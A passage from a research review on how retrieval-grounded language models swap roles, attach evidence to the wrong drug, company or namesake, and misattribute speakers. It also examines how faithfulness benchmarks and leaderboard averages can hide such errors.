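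A positive $\alpha$ moves the model towards its memory, and a negative $\alpha$ moves it towards the passage. In Qwen3-8B, steering towards the passage raised the share of answers that followed it from 37% to 56%. In Gemma 2 9B, steering towards memory raised the share of memorised answers from 33% to 81%. So the choice between sources has a usable internal representation, even if no fixed set of heads controls it. But even with steering towards the passage, at least a third of answers in all four models did not follow it.

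It isn't clear how these results apply to role swaps. The experiments set a name in the passage against a name in the model's memory, but in a role swap both names are in the passage. If a model's training favours "Morrow sued Halden" and the passage says "Halden sued Morrow", an attention head could copy "Morrow" from the passage and still help produce the remembered version.

### Expectations about who usually does what

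Nearly all of this evidence is about stored facts, such as who directed a particular film. A model also has general expectations about roles, such as that police officers usually arrest suspects, regulators fine companies, and large firms buy small ones. A report that a suspect made a citizen's arrest of an officer contradicts no stored fact about either person, but it goes against these expectations.

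A model is unlikely to have learned anything about the parties in private documents, such as a small company's contracts or a hospital's complaints file, so these documents should rarely conflict with facts it has stored. They can still conflict with its general expectations, which apply even to people and firms it has never come across.

Experiments on these expectations use sentences with reversed roles. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) lists pairs such as "The king exiled the rebel" and "The rebel exiled the king". Unlike the reversible sentences that Denning and colleagues used, these pairs describe events in which one party is the usual agent. A model that simply assumed the usual roles would be right about who exiled whom in the first sentence and wrong in the second.

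Early chatbots could replace the roles stated in a sentence with more likely ones. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested ChatGPT on sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter." ChatGPT chose the more likely reading, here that the daughter received the candle, 92% of the time. That is reasonable, since the writer probably left out a "to", and people often read such sentences the same way. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) found that models were only weakly sensitive to roles when processing the verb, but cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean they processed the roles wrongly.

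Emura and Sugawara (2026) ran the most informative experiment, in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. They gave seven models sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", followed by yes-or-no questions about who blended whom. In one condition the sentence appeared normally. In the other two they inserted arithmetic between the words ("The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender"), and the model had to ignore the arithmetic in one and also solve it in the other.

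When it also had to do sums, GPT-4o often reverted to the plausible reading, in which the bartender blends the cocktail. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency but stayed close to 100% accuracy. The presence of the sums was generally enough to push GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 toward the plausible reading, even when they were told to ignore the sums. Passive sentences and sentences about giving something to someone or buying something for them were among the most vulnerable. People showed a similar pattern in a small comparison, with accuracy on the implausible sentences falling from 92% to 75%.

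The models did well on the normal sentences partly because Emura and Sugawara kept only models and sentence types that passed a minimum score on them. Few real documents have sums between the words, but text extracted from a PDF can have page numbers, footnotes and table cells in the middle of sentences. This clutter might also push a model towards the expected roles.

A cocktail blending a bartender is impossible, whereas the roles in real documents are at most unusual. Unusual roles should conflict less with what the model already believes, but if the model swaps them, a reader is less likely to notice because the usual version looks right. Experiments on this seem scarce, and the existing ones use isolated sentences and mostly older models. A current model might well have no difficulty with a long report of a small supplier taking over its largest customer, but that remains to be tested.

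### When the document is wrong

Overriding a document can be right. Wu and colleagues point to Google's AI summaries that included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned satirical or mistaken pages. A model that followed every document would repeat every mistake and lie in its sources. Some false claims about who did what also do serious harm, such as a web page that accuses the wrong person of a crime.

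A model's prior knowledge gives little protection against this kind of error. In one ClashEval example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of a drug was 20 mg, and the correct figure was 30 mg. It rejected a document that gave 300 mg and answered 20, but it accepted one that gave 45. A document that reverses two companies in a lawsuit resembles the second case, because the reversed claim is still plausible. The protection is weakest for people who aren't famous, since the model has little or no knowledge of them to compare with the document.

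Silent correction also hides the error from the person who most needs to know about it. A lawyer checking a court filing that names the wrong company as the plaintiff needs a summary that preserves the mistake, preferably with a note that the parties are reversed in other records. Such a note resolves most of the apparent dilemma, because the model can report the document accurately and give the conflicting information in a separate sentence. Zahraei and colleagues count such answers as faithful, and they limit their criticism to requests for a source's claims. Someone who asks whether to drink bleach wants advice, so the model should use its background knowledge.

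### Instructions and training as remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to rely on the document. With this instruction, all five models in the three-regime experiment agreed almost perfectly with the false sentence. Li, Zhang and colleagues told models to "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and not to use what they called interior knowledge, which roughly halved the rate at which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 restored the original names.

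Kochelka and colleagues found no benefit from telling their models to treat every statement as authoritative and not to correct, hedge or refuse. The average score changed by only 0.012 points, but the larger models were already scoring about 4.9 out of 5 and had little room to improve. In Zahraei and colleagues' study, an instruction to be faithful improved the median model by 8.8 points, but five of the fifteen models got worse, and only five ended up above 93%.

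Gemma 3 12B, one of the five models that got worse, shows how the instruction's wording can backfire. Without the instruction, it often reported the source's claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out these disclaimers by forbidding the model to add any knowledge or opinion of its own, and its faithfulness on the most sensitive topics fell by 26 points. It would probably be better to tell a model to report the source's claims exactly, including any it considers false, and to put its objections in a separate note.

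These results are consistent with each other if the instruction works best on short factual questions and less well when the model has also learned to avoid repeating certain claims. In that case, it should work reasonably well for a question like "Who sued whom?", although none of the studies tested it on reversed roles. But a model told to follow the document will also follow it when the document is wrong, including when someone has planted false text for the model to find.

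Training can change the model's default behaviour. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted names to the training data, which reduced reliance on memory to negligible levels and improved results on unfamiliar questions by 4% to 7%. Huang and colleagues switched off a model's retrieval heads to generate unfaithful answers, then trained on these and on faithful answers, with each kind labelled. With this training and a step that favours faithful answers when the model responds, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 82.4% for faithfulness across five sets of questions, compared with 73.0% after ordinary training and 82.3% for the much larger GPT-4o.

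Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs so that a faithful summary of an unwelcome claim counted as the better answer, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. The same approach could target claims about who did what, using pairs in which the better answer keeps an unexpected agent and the worse answer replaces it with the usual one.

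## Real evidence attached to the wrong person, firm or drug

The fourth premise is that the passage is about the party the user asked about. When this premise fails, the answer accurately reports the content of a real passage but applies it to the wrong party. For example, a doctor asks about drug X, the search returns a trial of drug Y, and the answer presents the trial's results as evidence about X. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim call this error "deceptive grounding" in their 2026 paper of the same title. "Deceptive" refers to the effect on the reader, since the error doesn't require any intent by the model.

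### How the error passes three tests

In an invented example, a user asks, "Does drug X prevent relapses?" The closest passage in the collection is "In a trial with 412 patients, drug Y reduced relapses by 30%." The system answers, "Yes. In a trial with 412 patients, treatment reduced relapses by 30%," and cites the passage.

A test for invented content flags details that the supplied documents don't contain. It flags nothing here, because the trial, the number of patients and the 30% all come from the passage. A test for real citations also passes, because the cited passage exists and the search returned it. In a loosely worded faithfulness test, a judge decides whether the passage supports the sentence. The sentence mentions only "treatment", and drug Y is a treatment, so the judge can correctly answer yes.

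If the answer had named drug X, a careful judge would have noticed the mismatch. A looser test that split the sentence into three claims (the trial had 412 patients, relapses fell by 30%, the drug was X) might still give it a fairly good score, because two of the three would have support. Automatic detectors do miss errors like this. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), one category of missed errors includes facts about one entity applied to another.

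Rashkin and colleagues' standard would catch the error because it applies to the sentence's meaning in context. In an answer to a question about X, "treatment" means X, and the passage has no results for X.

The judge also has to require support for the whole claim. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, told models that a passage supports a claim only if it states or entails "the complete claim as written". That instruction alone wouldn't help with the answer about relapses, which as written doesn't mention X. The judge needs to restore the missing subject before checking the whole claim.

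Caruzzo and colleagues say that faithfulness checks cannot detect this error. That is true of checks that assess a sentence without the question, but not of Rashkin and colleagues' standard, which takes the question into account.

### Drugs

Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a factorial benchmark, which varies several conditions in combination so that researchers can separate their effects. Under the hardest conditions, the models attached evidence to the wrong drug in 8% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Those conditions were adversarial, so these rates show how badly models can do but are weak evidence of how often the error occurs in ordinary use. Still, the best model mostly avoided the error, which is encouraging.

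Models with extra medical training did badly, with rates of up to 86.7%, and Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse. One possible reason is that medical training teaches a model that a good answer about a drug includes a trial and a percentage, but doesn't teach it to check which drug the trial tested.

They also removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. Misattribution stopped completely, but the models made up evidence instead, which accounted for every remaining failure. This suggests that a model lacking evidence about X uses Y's if it is available and otherwise invents some. Keeping other drugs' trials out of the prompt would therefore make the errors easier to detect, since invented results don't appear in any document. Preventing the errors would also require the model to say when it has found no evidence about X.

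The most useful figure for everyday risk comes from a deployed system, where Caruzzo and colleagues examined 740 pairs of a drug and a disease. The error rate was 7.8%, or about one in thirteen. For recently approved drugs it was 13.6%, or about one in seven. That fits the idea of a gap, because a new drug has a short publication record and a search for it is more likely to return studies of older ones. New drugs are presumably also the ones that doctors most need to look up. (A check that the evidence concerns the right drug caught nearly all of these errors.)

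Even a perfect check of that kind would still miss some misleading answers. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that accurate statements from real sources can mislead patients when the system takes them out of context or leaves out important sources.

### The right drug, but the wrong patients

Evidence about the right drug can also come from the wrong patients. Krishna and colleagues assembled 14 sets of real clinical evidence, each built around one fixed claim. One claim concerned the cancer drug olaparib as first-line maintenance for ovarian cancer patients who had responded to their initial chemotherapy. An added passage reported good results for olaparib in patients whose cancer had come back. A model could read that passage correctly and still apply its results to the first-line patients.

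GPT-5.5 did not make this mistake. In each of three such sets, it ignored the passage about the wrong patients or setting in all five runs. This task was easier in two ways than the tests that produced the high error rates for drugs. GPT-5.5 was judging a claim, and its instructions included an "out of scope" label for passages that didn't fit. Krishna and colleagues also accepted a set only if the initial evidence was already enough to assess the claim, so there was no gap for the extra passage to fill.

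GPT-5.5 did make a different mistake about identity. A single clinical trial often leads to several papers, and the model counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all 15 runs across three sets. When Krishna and colleagues asked it directly which of two papers came from a separate trial, it was right in all 30 runs, so it could recognise that two papers shared a trial but didn't use this when weighing the evidence.

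An instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four runs in five to none in two further sets, but it made no difference with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. These numbers come from repeated runs on a handful of cases, so they are better evidence that the error exists than of how common it is.

If three newspapers print one agency's report about Halden, a system that counts them as three independent sources will overstate the evidence against the company.

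Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lazy Grounding* that true documents can also mislead search agents by answering a similar question instead of the one the user asked.

### Companies

Contracts and company filings follow standard forms, so a search can easily return the wrong firm's document. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched a collection of 362 documents for passages from non-disclosure agreements, which are often nearly identical apart from the names and dates. With a standard system, more than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong document. Adding a summary of about 150 characters to the start of each passage greatly reduced these errors across four legal collections, but the errors remained especially common for non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies.

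Reuter and colleagues measured only the search. A model given the wrong agreement might still answer correctly, because the right one may contain the same clause. But a lawyer needs to know what their own client signed, and the clauses worth asking about are usually the ones that differ between agreements.

Models also confuse companies even when they have the right documents. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The test included 2,500 questions that each drew on a single passage and 2,500 that required comparisons between companies. In a comparison of two companies, Houston and Cadiz, one model attributed Houston's improved cash position, and the reasons for it, to Cadiz, whose cash position had worsened.

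LLM judges found 3,964 more cases of misidentified companies in 42,500 answers to comparison questions than in the same number of answers to single-passage questions. Some increase was inevitable because a question about one company offers less opportunity for confusion. The count may also be too high, since an error was included even if only one of three judges reported it. But the task was clearly feasible, as human experts gave fully correct and complete answers to 82.7% of the comparisons. The best model, GPT-5 with web search, did so for 43.6%.

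Those models received all the relevant passages. When Jiang and colleagues used a search instead, it missed at least one relevant company in 57.6% of the questions about several companies. The model then had evidence about one company but none about another, and much the same gap led to misattribution with drugs.

Four models with extra financial training did particularly badly on comparisons, averaging 1.3%, down from 23.9% on single-passage questions. Jiang and colleagues blame training on single documents, which they think teaches models to guess from familiar patterns. However, general models of a similar size did just as badly. Fino1-14B, a finance model, fell from 30.7% to 1.6%, and the general model Qwen3-14B fell from 26.4% to 1.7%. Many of the wrong answers were also empty or off-topic rather than misattributed, so these results are weak evidence that specialisation makes misattribution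 worse. A fairer test would compare each model with the version it was trained from and count only misattributions.

### People who share a name

With drugs and companies, the name in the passage usually differs from the name in the question, but people often share names. *Namesakes* (2021) notes that Wikipedia has more than 20 entries under the name Michael Jackson, and most people with common names aren't in Wikipedia.

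In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) tested what models do with such names. They chose 500 names from Wikipedia, shared by 4.6 entries each on average. For each name, they retrieved five passages, which came from the pages of 2.2 people on average, and asked models to write a biography with citations using only those passages. The passage titles often identified the person, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models had the information they needed to tell the people apart.

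The model Llama 2 13B generated a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but it was another Dick Hanley, from American football, who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, but the facts are about two different people.

A common measure of factual accuracy, FActScore, gives this biography 100%. It splits a text $y$ into a set $A$ of small facts and calculates the share that the knowledge source $C$ (here, the whole of Wikipedia) supports:

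$$\text{FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbf 1[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups $A_i$, each containing the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then checks each group against $C_i$, the page of the one person who fits that group best:

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_i\sum_{a\in A_i}\mathbf 1[a\text{ is supported by }C_i]$$

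Suppose a biography presents ten facts as if they were about one man, but seven are true of a swimmer and three are true of another man with the same name. The biography scores 100% on FActScore and 70% on D-FActScore.

Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns show how many people a reader would think the text described and how many people its details actually came from.

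| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader sees | People in the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on the stricter score. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raises FActScore regardless of whom the sentences describe. Tulu copied less but was better at distinguishing between people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

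The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored less than two and a half points higher than the 13-billion one when a language model did the scoring. Adding examples with ambiguous names to the prompt didn't reliably help either. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better, at least when the passages' titles identify the person.

Chiang and Lee point out that citation recall, the share of sentences supported by the passages they cite, misses the same errors as FActScore. Each half of the Hanley biography could cite a page that supports it. Their models' recall was only 55% to 73%, too low for this problem to show in practice. Missing these errors will matter more as citations improve.

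D-FActScore is also limited as a check on the fourth premise, because it compares each group of facts with the person who fits them best, who may not be the person the user meant. If someone asks about the swimmer and receives an accurate biography of his namesake, the score is 100%. This wasn't a problem in Chiang and Lee's test, because the models received only a name and any person with that name was a valid subject. A real user usually has one person in mind, so a check has to establish that the facts all belong to one person and that this is the person the user meant.

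*AmbigDocs* (2024) similarly distinguishes "merged" answers, which combine facts about several entities with the same name, from "ambiguous" answers, which give a fact about one of them without identifying which. An ambiguous answer can be useful if nearly everyone who uses the name means the same person. It is riskier for a name like Jeffery Battle, because the user may not know that a Jeffrey Battle has a conviction.

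Comparing names can't distinguish people who share the same name, so a model needs other information about them. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), which tests models on records from the Mongol world, gave five models only the names from five pairs of different people with identical names. None of the models got any pair right.

Context helps identify people, but it can also mislead. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models judged whether similar names in transport research belonged to the same author, using paper titles, journals and the surnames of shared coauthors. Both were confident that seven pairs matched. Six did, but the seventh was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two different researchers who had worked with the same people. The shared colleagues apparently outweighed the difference in given names. Two engineers at Morrow called Lena Ortiz would be even harder to tell apart,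 because their names would match too.

### From drugs to people's acts

The clinical percentages don't estimate the error rate for claims about people, because the rate in any collection depends on how often it has nothing about the party in question but something similar about another. The same kind of error probably occurs in claims about people, since the Cadiz answer and the Hanley biography have the same structure, as do the false statements that James Keene alleges, some of which are true of Larry Hall. As with recently approved drugs, those most at risk are probably people with few documents about them.

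Drug names are designed to be distinct, so comparing names will catch most errors about drugs, but not errors about people who share a name. A trial of drug Y can be weak evidence about a closely related drug X, and a good answer might mention the trial while making clear that it tested Y. One man's conviction is no evidence about another man with the same name, so there is rarely a reason to include it.

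Current systems also attribute statements from meetings to the wrong people. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) searched for failures in AI meeting assistants and found 1,049, of which 168 (16%) attributed something to the wrong speaker. The share was 10.7% for GPT-5.2 and 19.5% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Because these are shares of failures rather than error rates, they don't establish that GPT-5.2 made fewer such errors. It may have had more failures of other kinds. All the speakers in a meeting appear in the same transcript, so a system can't avoid the problem by selecting the right document.

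Attaching evidence to the wrong subject is different from swapping roles, and the two errors need different information to detect:

| Error | Source | How the user understands the answer | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap | Halden sued Morrow. | Morrow sued Halden. | The roles in the source sentence |
| Wrong subject, different name | Drug Y reduced relapses. | Drug X reduced relapses. | The name in the source and in the question |
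| Wrong subject, same name | Halden, the manufacturer, sued Morrow. | Halden, the insurer, sued Morrow. | A further detail, such as the line of business |

In a role swap, both parties took part in the event, but the answer gets the relation between them wrong. With a wrong subject, the relation can be right, but the party the user has in mind may have had nothing to do with the event. Removing documents about other parties can therefore prevent a wrong subject, as it did with drugs, but not a role swap, because any document that states who sued whom has to mention both companies.

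A simple precaution against confusing namesakes is to include an identifying detail in the answer. If the system replies "Halden, the pump manufacturer, sued Morrow," a user who meant the insurer can see the mistake immediately. This works only if the source contains that detail, and the news item about Halden doesn't mention what the company makes.

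## What faithfulness benchmarks measure and what their averages hide

Faithfulness benchmarks test how well answers agree with supplied documents, so frequent errors about who did what should lower models' scores. Some of those scores are very good. On a leaderboard that Vectara, a company selling tools for grounded systems, renewed in late 2025, only 3.3% of the best model's summaries failed the check. Such results could suggest that grounding works well enough in practice, even if retrieval, binding and the rest all fail sometimes. How far they support that conclusion depends on what the benchmarks count.

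### How a benchmark arrives at one number

Researchers collect source texts and pair each with a request, such as a question or an instruction to summarise. Several models respond to each request. The researchers then divide the responses into claims or sentences, or leave them whole, and people or an automatic grader compare each unit with its source. A model's score is the share of its units that pass.

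The number of role errors a model could make depends on the source documents. One document in FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, is a list of money-saving tips for students, which probably mentions few people who could be confused with each other. A court file gives a model many more opportunities for such errors.

The unit of scoring matters at least as much, because small error rates add up over a long answer. If 1.5% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, about 74% of answers with 20 claims contain no error ($0.985^{20}\approx0.74$). The same answers would score 98.5% on a benchmark that scores each claim and 74% on one that scores whole answers.

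### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding scores whole answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (2,500 on average) from fields such as finance, medicine and law. People wrote the requests, and the researchers removed any that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. Three LLM judges from different companies grade each answer. An answer passes only if it properly addresses the request and the prompt supports every claim that needs support. Without the first requirement, a model could score well by giving vague answers.

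Some of the requests directly call for a claim about who did what. One supplies a document on how different US appeals courts had approached a law on medical marijuana and asks what the First Circuit concluded. An answer that gave another court's conclusion should fail if the judges notice the error, but it would count the same as an answer with an invented statistic.

When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the leaderboard, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version with better judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by GPT-5 with 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 62.1%. Because the judges had changed, the lower scores don't mean that models had become less faithful. In a test of the original judges, each had passed between a third and just over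 half of the ungrounded answers. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2% (The Aggregate Digest, *AI Benchmark Digest*, 2026), two points above the leading score from December, which had a margin of error of two points either way.

Even the best models fail on about one answer in four on this benchmark, but the failure rate per claim must be much lower. If the answers average 20 claims and all the failures come from unsupported ones, a score of 76% corresponds to about 1.4% of claims being unsupported.

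### Vectara's leaderboard

In Vectara's simpler benchmark, each model is asked to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only what is in them. An automatic checker scores each summary from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 count as hallucinated. Refusals don't count against a model, but Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the 3.3% rate. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Vectara breaks the results down by topic, length and complexity, but not by kind of error. It finds higher rates for longer and more complex articles. Complexity is a poor substitute for kind of error because a text can be hard to summarise without describing what people do to each other. One of Vectara's examples of a difficult text is a manual on how an electronic device starts up.

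A third set of scores comes from FaithJudge, an LLM judge whose prompt includes examples of errors that people have labelled. Three models appear both in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) and in the December 2025 results for FACTS Grounding:

| Model | Failed on FACTS Grounding | Hallucination rate with FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | 6.3% |
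| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | 11.9% |

The same models fail roughly four to five times as often on one test as on the other. The tests use different documents, requests and judges, so neither column is wrong. But whether faithfulness scores are high depends largely on the test.

### A benchmark with human labels

Automatic graders make mistakes, so some researchers pay people to do the grading. For *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected summaries of 150 documents, including news, government reports, medical papers, meetings and interviews. Three workers judged each summary sentence. To help them, one language model generated an argument that the sentence was faithful, another generated an argument that it wasn't, and a third checked both arguments against the source.

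The score is the share of faithful sentences. In English, the six large language models scored between 83.5% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 89.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and all six scored lower in Chinese. The workers used a list of error types, but the headline score combines them.

The workers often disagreed about whether a sentence was faithful. Their agreement was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was higher for news (0.67) than for meetings (0.50), where much of the content is about who said what. This much disagreement makes a gap of a point or two between models hard to interpret. Still, two experts checked the labels, and the workers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences) was 93% when measured against the experts' judgments.

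### The share of errors that misstate the source

None of these headline scores separates role errors from other errors. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, a study of summaries of book-length texts. They gave models 16 recent novels, each about 100,000 tokens long, and asked 814 questions about particular passages. GPT-4o then judged each sentence of the answers and sorted the unfaithful ones by type.

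Across six models, 95% of the errors added content that wasn't in the source, and only 5% misstated content that was. Of those misstatements, 54% were relation errors, 45% were entity errors, and 1% were whole sentences that contradicted the source because of several combined mistakes.

This is good evidence that role errors are a small part of the problem. But these models made so many errors that even a small share of them can affect a noticeable share of sentences. On average, 42% of sentences were unfaithful for questions about themes and 45% for questions about the plot. If 5% of those unfaithful sentences contain role errors, that is about 2% of all sentences.

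That 2% includes errors other than role errors. An entity error can be a wrong number, and a relation error can be a wrong verb or adjective. If the source has "Halden sued Morrow", then "Halden threatened Morrow" is a relation error that keeps both companies in their roles. "Morrow sued Halden" could get either label, since the names are in the wrong places and the relation between them is wrong. Like the entity category in the FRANK scheme, these labels can't show how many errors were swaps.

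The 95% counted as additions may also include some role errors. GPT-4o compared each sentence only with the question's 4,000-token excerpt, although the model answering the question had the whole book. A true detail from another chapter could therefore count as an addition, and so could a sentence that credited one character with something another had done a hundred pages earlier. This can't have happened constantly, because GPT-4o's labels matched experts' labels 92% of the time on a sample. But additions outnumber misstatements nineteen to one, so reclassifying even a few per cent of them as misstatements would raise the number of misstatements a lot.

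The models date from 2024, and the summaries are of fiction. Novels are full of people doing things to each other, so the low share isn't due to a lack of opportunity. But characters in a novel tend to be much easier to tell apart than the parties to similar contracts.

### Speakers in chats and meetings

Some studies of conversation summaries directly record one type of role error, crediting a statement to the wrong speaker. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators look for ten kinds of error in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 chats between a person and an AI assistant.

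Annotators found speaker misattribution, turns in the wrong order, or both in 24% of the summaries, so misattribution affected at most 24%. Where it occurred, it affected one sentence on average, so at most about 5.5% of the 835 summary sentences credited the wrong speaker, and probably fewer. Even so, these conversations should have been easy to summarise, because each had only two speakers, who took turns, and none was longer than 20 turns.

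Another of the ten kinds, "viewpoint distortion", appeared in 20.8% of summaries. It means presenting something a speaker said as true, which is close to reporting an allegation as an act. For example, an assistant in one chat says it is looking up a recipe. A summary that reports the lookup as fact goes further than the chat does, because the assistant may never have done it.

Ramnath and colleagues also report that 70.3% of summaries contained at least one hallucination. This overall figure leaves out viewpoint distortion, which they consider acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in, say, a bank's record of a call with a customer. Their reasoning is sensible, but a bank choosing a model by its overall hallucination rate would not learn how often the model distorts viewpoints.

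Meetings are harder because more people speak. In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) had people label the errors in 200 summaries of meetings with nine speakers on average. They found coreference errors in 19% of the summaries and hallucinations in 62%. The coreference category includes statements credited to the wrong participant, but also references the model failed to resolve and necessary mentions it left out.

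Neither percentage is an estimate for current systems. Kirstein and colleagues wanted a varied set of mistakes to test an error detector on, so they included summaries from older models that tend to make severe errors, and 31 summaries with no errors. The newest models in the set were GPT-3.5 and a small version of Phi-3.

In the more recent search for failures in AI meeting assistants described earlier, 16% of the failures were attributions to the wrong speaker. In the study of novels, misstatements of every kind made up only 5% of errors. The two studies classify errors differently, but the contrast suggests that the share of role errors depends heavily on the task, so a figure from one kind of document is a poor estimate for another.

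Benchmarks of this kind also miss any error that was already in the transcript. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the speech software credits Sara with Rosa's remark about the risk of overfitting. A summary that also credits Sara is faithful to the transcript and would pass. He, Guan and colleagues also found that models as strong as GPT-4o could make subtle mistakes when summarising a correct transcript, so correcting the speaker labels would remove only some of the errors.

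### How an average can hide a high rate

Suppose a benchmark checks 10,000 claims and finds 200 errors, and that 2,000 of the claims are role claims. These numbers are invented, but they show how much one average can conceal:

| Claims | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role claims | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Other claims | 8,000 | 100 | 1.25% |
| All claims | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The overall rate $e$ is a weighted average of the rate for role claims, $r$, and the rate for other claims, $o$:

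$$e=w\,r+(1-w)\,o$$

Here $w$ is the share of claims that are role claims. With $w=0.2$, an error rate of 5% on role claims and 1.25% on other claims gives an average of $0.2\times5\%+0.8\times1.25\%=2\%$. Someone who used that average to judge an answer about who sued whom would underestimate the risk of error by a factor of 2.5.

A second model might make 20 errors on the role claims (1%) and 180 on the others (2.25%). Its overall error rate would also be 2%, although it would make only a fifth as many errors about who did what as the first model. Scoring whole answers wouldn't distinguish the two models either. If every answer had ten claims, two of them role claims, and errors were independent, about 82% of each model's answers would be free of errors.

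A falling overall error rate can be misleading in the same way. If the first model's developers cut its other errors from 100 to 20 without affecting the role errors, its overall rate would fall from 2% to 1.2%. The rate for role claims would still be 5%, and role errors would have risen from half of all errors to five-sixths. This could easily happen, because developers have good reason to start with additions if those are the most common errors.

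A low average error rate does limit the error rate for role claims. Even if every error were a role error, $r$ could not exceed $e/w$. If the overall error rate is 2% and role claims make up a fifth of all claims, $r$ is at most 10%. If they make up half, as they might in summaries of lawsuits, $r$ is at most 4%. Calculating this limit requires $w$, which the leaderboards from Google and Vectara are not set up to measure.

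### Whether role errors are rare and becoming rarer

The more optimistic reading of the evidence has good support. In the novels, misstatements were a twentieth of all errors, and in Kochelka and colleagues' experiment, the largest models reversed relations much less often than the small ones. If additions outnumber misstatements nineteen to one, a developer with limited time should probably work on additions, because a reader who relies on an invented event is no better off than one who relies on an account of a lawsuit with the parties reversed.

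Errors that swap who did what are harder to catch than additions, because they introduce nothing new for a text search to find. Automatic graders may also miss role errors, and benchmarks that rely on those graders would then undercount them. When Ramnath and colleagues asked GPT-5 which of their summaries misattributed a statement, its balanced accuracy was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The leaderboards don't show whether role errors are becoming rarer, because they don't report these errors separately. A decline is plausible, given how much better models have become at reading. The leaderboards also can't show a long-term trend in overall faithfulness, since Google has changed its judges and Vectara has changed its articles. In Cheng and colleagues' results, where the same judges scored all the models, newer models were not always more faithful. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost twenty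 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of those failures may have been answers that didn't address the request, and the newer models could still have made fewer role errors.

The best current models probably make fewer role errors than the models in most of these studies, but long documents with many similar parties remain largely untested.

To show whether average scores hide errors about who did what, a benchmark would need to count role claims as well as role errors. Annotators would mark every claim that assigns an act or a statement to someone, and record whether each error was a swap, a wrong party or a wrong speaker. The documents should include many in which several parties could have done the same thing. Successive models would summarise the same documents, and annotators would apply the same rules each time. The usual averages would be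 a fair guide if the error rate for role claims were no higher than for other claims and fell with each generation, but not if it stayed several times higher while the average improved.

The sample would also have to be large. An observed error rate of 5% among 2,000 role claims puts the true rate between about 4% and 6%. With 200 claims, the range is 2% to 8%. Measuring very reliable models takes even larger samples, because finding no errors in 3,000 claims shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

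Min et al. and Ramnath et al. have each collected human labels for individual sentences, so someone could mark which of those sentences make role claims. That would give a first comparison with modest effort, although only for models from 2024 or earlier.

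## What a citation shows, and what audits of deployed systems found

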